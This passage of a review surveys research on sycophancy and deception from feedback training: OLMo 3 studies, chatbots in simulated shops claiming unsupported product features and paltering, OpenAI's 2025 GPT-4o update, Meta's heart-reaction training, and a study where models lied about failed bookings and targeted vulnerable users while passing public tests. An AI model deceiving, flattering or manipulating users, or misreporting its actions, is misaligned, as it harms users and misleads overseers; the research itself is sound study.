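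*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reaches the opposite conclusion about one of the same models. The team asked OLMo 3 factual questions, then challenged its correct answers with short objections. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

The training pairs contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. If a model learns whatever the reward gap favors, such pairs should have taught it to correct people. But it mattered which models had written the answers. In half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected answers, and the large model caved in under challenge 22.5 times as often. OLMo 3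 apparently learned this difference along with the difference in quality. When the team trained on that half with the labels swapped, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Raters' preference for agreement is therefore one cause of sycophancy, but a model can also learn it from pairs in which nobody rewarded agreement.

The two teams' results for OLMo 3 conflict less once the tests are compared:

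| Test of OLMo 3 | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after rebuttals of growing strength (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Sides with the user's opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validates the user or avoids challenge when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
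| Drops a correct answer after a short objection (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers*) | not tested | 12% | 32% | about the same |

GPT-5.5 wrote the rebuttals in the first row, which escalated from a simple objection to one with a citation. They overturned most correct answers even before preference training, so there was less room for an increase than with the short objections. In the second row, the biggest rise after supervised fine-tuning came from the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't use preferences. For Tülu 3, both teams found that preference training slightly reduced the tendency to drop correct answers.

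### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues explain more of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They measured the probability that 13 versions of open models gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. The versions came from five families and ranged from base models to released ones. They then added a claim that a wrong option was correct, either in the question or as a reply to the model's answer.

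A user's claim changes a model's answer only if it shifts the odds by more than the answer's lead over the option the user suggests. Suppose a model gives the right answer odds of 20 to 1 against a wrong one, and the user's claim cuts those odds by a factor of 10. The right answer still wins at 2 to 1. If the lead had been 5 to 1, the same claim would have reversed the answer. Post-training, meaning all training after text prediction, made the leads about 2 to 20 times larger on a logarithmic scale. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than base models when the claim was part of the question, but they did not give the claim less weight.

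Every base model already shifted toward an option when told it was right, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. Mentioning an option without saying it was right had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the shift was not deference.

Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. When the user said only that an answer seemed wrong, the base models mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. The tendency to give in appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then strengthened it in one model family and weakened it in another.

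When the reply named a wrong answer, even confident models often switched to it. Several released models switched on nearly all of the questions they had been surest about. In the worked example, a model that strongly favours the truth is hard to shift, but these models gave the truth a very high probability and still abandoned it as soon as someone disagreed. A model's answer without pushback is a poor guide to how it behaves under pressure, and training can affect the two separately.

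On this account, Perez and colleagues found agreement in base models because they measured deference to a view in the prompt. Other researchers measured whether models gave in during a conversation, and found that trained assistants did. Yao and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, read only the first letter of each answer and allowed a single reply, so the results may differ for longer arguments.

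### What counts as sycophancy

OLMo 3's scores range from about a third to more than nine tenths, depending on the test. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and notes that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. In ordinary use, "sycophancy" implies insincere flattery for personal gain, and it is unclear what would correspond to that in a language model.

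Some kinds of agreement are hard to classify as sycophancy. On matters of opinion, there may be no correct answer for the model to abandon. In the advice test, emotionally validating the user and avoiding direct guidance both count towards the score, though comfort may be what a grieving person needs. Changing an answer can also be reasonable, because a user's objection is some evidence that the answer was wrong, and stronger evidence if the user is an expert. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines this question.

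Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. Their grader first decides whether the user's claim is valid, then whether the answer failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. Endorsing a true claim therefore never counts as sycophancy, nor does acknowledging a personal experience when that is appropriate. This approach comes closest to capturing epistemic risk because it measures whether the answer supports a belief the user should not hold. However, every score depends on the grader's view of which claims are valid, and validity is hardest to settle for moral and personal claims.

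Sycophancy may also come from several mechanisms inside the model. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program that saw only the text distinguished the modes with only 57.8% accuracy, but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward. Training that suppresses one mode might therefore leave the others in place, even if the answers look alike.

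### Current rates

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran the broadest recent comparison of leading models. They gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages written to induce agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. This wide range shows that training a chatbot doesn't inevitably make it sycophantic, although the comparison can't show which part of the training made the difference. All 14 models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

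Models agreed most with users who seemed least open to disagreement. The average rate of agreement was 34.2% when users showed little openness and 14.0% when they showed a lot.

Many chatbots also keep a profile of the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect. The users were fictional and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so these rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations.

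### Remedies

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the reward gap directly by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = (1/k) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the worked example, a penalty of exactly 1 point makes the rewards for endorsement and correction equal. The model therefore keeps endorsing the false belief 40% of the time. Of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, this one is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the penalty should preserve as much as possible of RLHF's other benefits. But the penalty only prevents an increase in agreement, and a model that endorses a false belief that often is still a bad source.

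The penalty also requires a program that detects agreement and a way of knowing which beliefs are false. During training, the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by using soft endorsements that the detector misses. And for many of the questions people ask, developers don't know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman had tried a simpler one, announced in CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). Their detector measured signs of sycophancy in a model's internal activity, and subtracting its score from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

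Other remedies change the training examples. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which the truth of a claim didn't depend on the user's opinion. If most of the behaviour is in place before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found, changing the earlier training makes more sense than correcting the model at the end. The text most strongly associated with sycophancy in their models came from supervised fine-tuning, especially from datasets built around fictional personas, though this doesn't prove that these datasets caused it.

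*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that removing up to 60,000 pairs that an established method had flagged as responsible had little effect on OLMo 3's sycophancy. Training on about 75,000 pairs drawn at random from those written by the two Qwen models increased sycophancy as much as training on the whole dataset. Swapping the labels worked, but it trains a model to prefer the answers of a much weaker one. The paper instead recommends drawing preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

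There is less evidence on changing what raters are told to reward. Community Alignment's small gap suggests that who the raters are and how they are asked can matter, but its prompts and answers also differ from those in the other datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with AI judges instead of people. They wrote pairs of grading instructions, one promoting a value such as supportiveness and the other its opposite, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each set. The instructions promoting social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

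After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and those trained on the opposite values did so 36.9% of the time. The difference was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. Of 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Developers who ask for supportive answers may therefore get some unwanted agreement unless they also ask for necessary corrections.

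The easiest way to reduce sycophancy is to change the model's input, which requires no training. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models agree more when the user seems more committed to a view. Telling a model to rephrase the user's message as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Users can do this themselves by asking "Is this true?" instead of saying "I believe this is true." For chatbots with memory, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile when a question calls for factual correction.

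All of these methods risk making a model stubborn. A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test that counts only how often it abandons correct answers, but it would also ignore users who point out real mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) names this risk in its title. A better test would also check whether the model accepts good corrections.

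According to Yao and colleagues, a model should keep a firmly held answer when someone objects without giving a reason, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and change its answer more readily when it was initially unsure. None of the models they tested did all three, but each behavior appeared in at least one model.

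## Rewarding satisfaction before the outcome is known

An answer can also please people by giving them a new false belief. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a shopper who asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three sets have 8K, and they cost $1,438 and $1,860. The third costs $1,010, but the shop's data do not give its resolution. The chatbot, trained to satisfy customers, says that the $1,010 set has 8K, and the shopper chooses it.

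A shopper who rates the chatbot at this point will probably be pleased, because they seem to have saved $428. Any disappointment comes after the television arrives, too late to affect the rating. The rating therefore measures what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by promising more. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study could search a passage or run a test, but the shopper has nothing to check the claim against. A thumbs-up at the end of any conversation has the same problem if the user has not yet followed the advice.

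### An experiment with simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues built a simulated marketplace in which each shop offered three versions of a product, such as a television or a laptop, with eight features each. Only the shop's chatbot could see the features. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, talking to the chatbots of two shops and choosing the one whose service it found more satisfactory. The team used 10,000 of these choices to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They call this RLHF, although the feedback came from a simulation, not from people.

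To check whether people would choose the same way, the team showed ten of the scenarios to 30 people each. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated shopper. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulated shopper that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of matching all ten.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, examined what the trained chatbots told shoppers. The team wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The chatbot's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted in one version, did not specify the feature in another, and showed that the product lacked it in the third. The team focused on the cheapest product because shoppers are happiest when that product has the feature, so an honest "no" disappoints them most. A language model then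 classified what the chatbot claimed.

The results for Llama-3-8B, before and after training, were:

| What the chatbot's data showed | Claimed the feature was present | Expressed uncertainty | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

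Llama-2-7B changed similarly. Its rate of unfounded claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the data did not specify the feature, and its rate of false claims rose from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent.

After this training, a shopper learns almost nothing from hearing that a product has the feature. The data supported about 73% of Llama-3-8B's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. Because the three versions were equally common, the data would support 33% of the claims made by a chatbot that claimed the feature every time.

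Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplified deception more when the truth was unknown, which holds for the absolute increase but not the relative one. The deception rate rose by 64 percentage points when the data did not specify the feature, roughly quadrupling, and by 56 points when the feature was absent, an almost sixfold increase.

The false claims also led to bad purchases. The team gave a shopper −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In the television example, the $1,438 set scores 1 and the $1,860 set 0.77. After reinforcement learning on immediate satisfaction, Llama-2-7B's simulated shoppers averaged −0.71, much worse than if they had bought nothing. Yet most gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. The instructions reserved that rating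 for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", but asking raters to reward accuracy doesn't help if they can't observe it.

The experiment is an unusually clear case of the problem because its designers built the conflict into it. The shopper has one essential requirement, the chatbot has all the information, and training does not penalize the chatbot for a false promise. Real shoppers can often read a specification sheet, and real shops have to deal with returns. Both models are also very small by current standards. The result shows that rewarding early satisfaction can produce false claims on a large scale, but it does not measure how often commercial chatbots make them.

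### What the chatbot knew and what it claimed

Training might have made the chatbot worse at reading the product data, or it might have left that ability intact and changed only what the chatbot told shoppers. To distinguish the two, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly, in a multiple-choice question, whether a product had the feature. They treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief, then compared this with its claims to shoppers using a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

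Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the chatbot's internal belief, from 0 to 1, and its claim about the feature, which counts as 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". The vertical bars mean that the sign of r is ignored.

Suppose a chatbot gives two televisions a 90% chance of having 8K and two others a 10% chance. If it claims 8K only for the two likely sets, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims 8K for one of the unlikely sets, r falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. If it claims 8K for one likely and one unlikely set, its claims have no relation to its beliefs, and the index is 1. If it lies consistently, claiming 8K only for the two unlikely sets, the index is again 0 because its claims still depend on its beliefs, but r is −1 instead of 1.

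Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The chatbot's positive claims increased most for features that it rated as unlikely when asked directly. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. The table partly supports this, since even after training the chatbot claimed absent features less often than present ones, so the information still affected its answers, though far less than before.

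The measure of belief is crude. The direct question allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model could not answer that the data left the feature unspecified. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that the probability of the first word may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The evidence that the chatbot contradicted its own belief is therefore strongest for features that were absent according to the data.

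The index can also mislead when a model's beliefs hardly vary. Liang and colleagues report values of 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o on a different test. The prompt told the assistant about a flaw in a product or service, and they tested whether the assistant would disclose it. If a model is sure of the flaw every time, the correlation will be close to zero however often it discloses the flaw, so these values are weak evidence that the two models were indifferent to the truth.

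### Misleading without a false statement

In another scenario, a shopper needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The data listed HEPA filters for two models, at $302 and $363, but did not specify the filter type of a third, at $268. Before training, the chatbot correctly recommended the $302 model. After training, it called the $268 model the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", praised its price and bagless design, and did not mention that its filter type was unknown.

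Liang and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. They also had OpenAI's o3-mini label answers for unverified claims, vague "weasel words" and empty rhetoric. All four became more common in the marketplace after training. Paltering increased the most, by 57.8%, and was linked to a larger loss for the shopper than before. With the other three held constant, paltering was associated with a purchase score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards.

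The labels are less reliable than the results on false claims. When 1,200 people judged a sample of answers from another test, their agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. o3-mini matched the majority on 70% to 90% of answers, depending on the label, and on every answer where at least 80% of people agreed. In a follow-up, people endorsed its labels about 90% of the time, but they had read its reasoning first, which probably swayed them. Classifying whether a chatbot said that a television has 8K is much easier, although these human studies did not cover it.

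The increases were also much smaller outside the marketplace. In 2,400 conversations with 100 kinds of assistant, from car salespeople to financial advisers, each of the four became 8% to 10% more common. Even without further training on feedback, prompts that asked an assistant to serve both a user and a company increased unverified claims by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The dispute over "bullshit"

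The index takes its name from Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as talk without regard for the truth. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. A chatbot that claims 8K almost regardless of its data is more like this politician than a liar.

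Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program can be indifferent to anything. Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT can be indifferent to truth, because this requires only a lack of concern for it. They call speech produced with this indifference "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, which a program without a mind could not have.

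Fisher objects that such a program could not produce even soft bullshit, because on the usual view *saying* anything requires intentions. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not depend on a mind, under which a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without assessing whether the answer is true. Models can bullshit in this sense but don't have to. In autumn 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. A month later, it answered the same prompt that it knew of no such incident.

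In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) attributes the indifference to training. DeVilling argues that if the reward depends on how satisfied people are, truth has no influence on it, and a model will learn to sound sure whether or not it has grounds. This argument fits the marketplace well, because the simulated shopper could not observe the truth, but it goes too far as an account of RLHF in general. Raters notice some errors, and GPT-4 became much more truthful on TruthfulQA after RLHF. DeVilling supports the argument with examples and earlier research, not a new experiment.

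Other critics reject the label altogether. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that applying Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT has implausible implications and that the word is counterproductive in debates about education. In a talk, Jeremy Wyatt proposed a definition based on the quality of a model's output, without reference to the speaker's attitude.

The shopper is equally misled on any of these views, but the right remedy depends on the gap between the chatbot's answers to direct questions and its claims to shoppers. If the chatbot already has the right information, giving it more product data won't make it honest, but changing the reward might.

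### Feedback after the outcome

Liang and colleagues changed the reward by delaying the feedback, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and then buys a product or leaves. A world model, which is a language model that simulates the consequences, then shows whether the product meets the requirement. The shopper chooses between the two shops only after seeing this result. The rest of the training is unchanged.

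The two kinds of feedback reward different things:

immediate feedback ≈ expected benefit, given what the shopper *believes* after the conversation

hindsight feedback ≈ expected benefit, given what the product is *actually* like

A chatbot can increase a shopper's satisfaction before the outcome is known by making the shopper more optimistic, but it can increase satisfaction afterward only by helping the shopper make a better decision.

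In the simulations, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback had an average purchase score of −0.71, and the version trained with hindsight scored 0.18. The hindsight version's satisfaction ratings were lower, averaging 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.97 for immediate feedback. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would therefore have kept the chatbot that harmed its customers. Direct preference optimisation gave similar purchase scores, −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight. Reinforcement learning with hindsight still scored 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes instead of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

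The team then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

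| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one led to far worse purchases. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how good the purchase was. These human ratings are direct evidence that satisfaction at the end of a conversation can be a poor guide to whether the advice was sound.

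The study has clear limits. The purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and there were only ten scenarios, so the results could depend on a few products. None of the feedback used in training came from people. The study also didn't include a chatbot without preference training, so it shows that hindsight feedback is better than immediate feedback, but not that it is better than no preference training. The team's other tests give some evidence on this. On one set of hallucination tests, average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight, even though the model had been trained only on shopping.

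### Outcomes that stay hidden

Hindsight corrects only the errors that the outcome reveals. In one scenario, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 model was suitable, and the shopper bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the shopper had no reason to complain and never learned about the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the shopper full information, but real customers rarely learn that much about products they didn't buy.

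Some consequences also take too long to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback gets closer to the ideal as the rater sees further ahead, provided that the rater's choices follow a formula like Bradley-Terry. The largest possible error in the difference between two answers' values is

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of later steps the rater sees and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A shopper learns what matters when the television arrives, but someone who asks whether to change careers may not know for years.

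Simulation can replace waiting for real outcomes, but it is only as accurate as the world model's predictions. In the marketplace, the simulation only had to establish whether a product met a stated requirement. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot gains nothing by distorting the world model's errors, because its conversation with the shopper does not affect the simulated outcome. But the chatbot can still learn from those errors. If the world model wrongly predicts that a supplement will cure a user's insomnia, the simulated user's feedback rewards the chatbot for recommending it.

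## Training on ratings from users of deployed chatbots

Users of a deployed chatbot know things that a paid rater can't. Someone who runs a piece of code finds out whether it works, and someone who asks about their own lease can check the answer against it. Their ratings also cost the developer almost nothing to collect. But few users rate answers, those who do get no instructions on what to reward, and many rate advice before they know how it turned out.

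### Who reacts and why

Paid raters judge the answers the developer gives them, while users choose whether to react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of replies get a heart, and hearts are more common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. People often use them to end a chat warmly, so a heart may mean only that the conversation ended pleasantly.

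Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people came back. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. Hearts are therefore a reasonable measure of whether people like the product, but not of whether its answers are true.

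Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied logs from Chatbot Arena and from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. On reading them, the researchers found that users tended to praise a model for complying with inappropriate requests.

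Users' written replies contain more information than their ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Users tried again with a clarification or complaint in 26.5% of messages and expressed praise in 1.25%. The first category includes any refinement of a request, so only some of these messages report an error.

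### From a reaction to a new model

Ordinary reward models learn from comparisons between answers, but a chatbot user normally sees only one answer and rates it with a heart or a thumbs-down. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart, given the conversation so far. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because very few would otherwise have had one.

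The team removed the comparisons from an Anthropic dataset of paired answers by keeping only one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences. Telling what a reaction refers to is harder, because a heart at the end of a long chat may be for an earlier answer.

The finished reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. However, it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. Meta concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

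A user's reaction affects other users only after the developer trains and releases a new version, which can happen quickly. One round of Meta's reinforcement learning took a day or two on 256 chips. The new version can then reach hundreds of millions of people within days of its release, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of this episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed three days later with more detail.

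The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

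Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. It launched the new version despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call.

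The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new training signal. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will do well on a test that counts them.

OpenAI knew directly what it had changed, which tests it had run and why it had launched the update, but its explanation of what caused the sycophancy is more tentative. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its earlier account, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

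Neither account reports how much sycophancy rose, how much weight the ratings had, or what happened when OpenAI trained the model without them. The ratings are therefore a plausible contributor, but OpenAI has not shown that they were the cause.

A simple example shows how an added signal could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 2 points higher on predicted thumbs-ups. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs-ups have 10%, the honest answer scores 0.7 points higher overall (0.9 minus 0.2). If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 minus 0.6), even though the honest answer still leads by 1 point on the main signal.

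OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and to announce even subtle updates.

In May 2025, OpenAI's release process did not yet include tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on an August 2026 update, includes them. In the report's simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced, but experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

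### Meta's controlled comparison

Han and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three were also trained with a helpfulness reward, based on expert raters' preferences and weighted 0.7, and a safety reward weighted 0.3. The team randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

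| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies, so the improvement came from very few replies. The helpfulness score covers all replies to a fixed set of prompts. The paper reports that this score fell by 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in reward scores aren't meaningful because only the differences between scores can be interpreted. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 implies that expert raters would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time.

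The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The experiment shows that training on user approval can pull a model away from what expert raters consider helpful. It did not measure sycophancy or factual accuracy. Meta recommends using predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

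### Training that singled out vulnerable users

Stronger pressure for approval might teach a model worse habits than saying goodbye. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, since such a model could harm real people. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, it replied to users played by another language model, which also supplied the ratings. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations with KTO, a relative of direct preference optimisation that learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

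Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks.
- When users raised political topics, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.
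- In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user already wanted to hear that.

Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users willing to do so. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and still gave the others appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on describing the vulnerable users as gullible, so the model could tell the groups apart by other differences.

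This can happen without a malicious developer. If two groups reward different answers, a model that can distinguish them gets a higher reward by answering them differently. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually less exposed to this, because the model has no information about the individual rater and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A user's messages and a memory of past chats can reveal that user's own weaknesses.

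### Why average scores miss the harm

Suppose a model gives harmful advice to 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of everyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, its overall rate of harmful advice is 2.8%, which looks like a small problem spread evenly across users. A test whose prompts include no vulnerable users would measure a rate of 1%.

Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with simulated users, 2% of them vulnerable, scored the same as before training. Even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers, training often left the scores unchanged. To find the problem, a developer would have to check the model's behaviour on conversations like those in its training data, which outside evaluators usually can't see.

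Adding safety training made the problem harder to detect. The team mixed two public safety datasets into each round, and in some runs these made up as much as 75% of the data. This barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the models' scores on the public tests.

The team also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users to give up on booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this kind of subtle manipulation. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones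 that remained.

The study shows that a small minority of users who reward manipulation can be enough for a chatbot to learn to target them, and that a developer running ordinary tests could miss this. The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate answers, so the study can't show how many real people would reward manipulation. It also doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned to target users this way.

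### Corrections and error reports

A thumbs-down tells a developer that something went wrong, but not what. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much more a model can do with a fuller report. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts and had another model plant errors in them. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would have deleted every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback:

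| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

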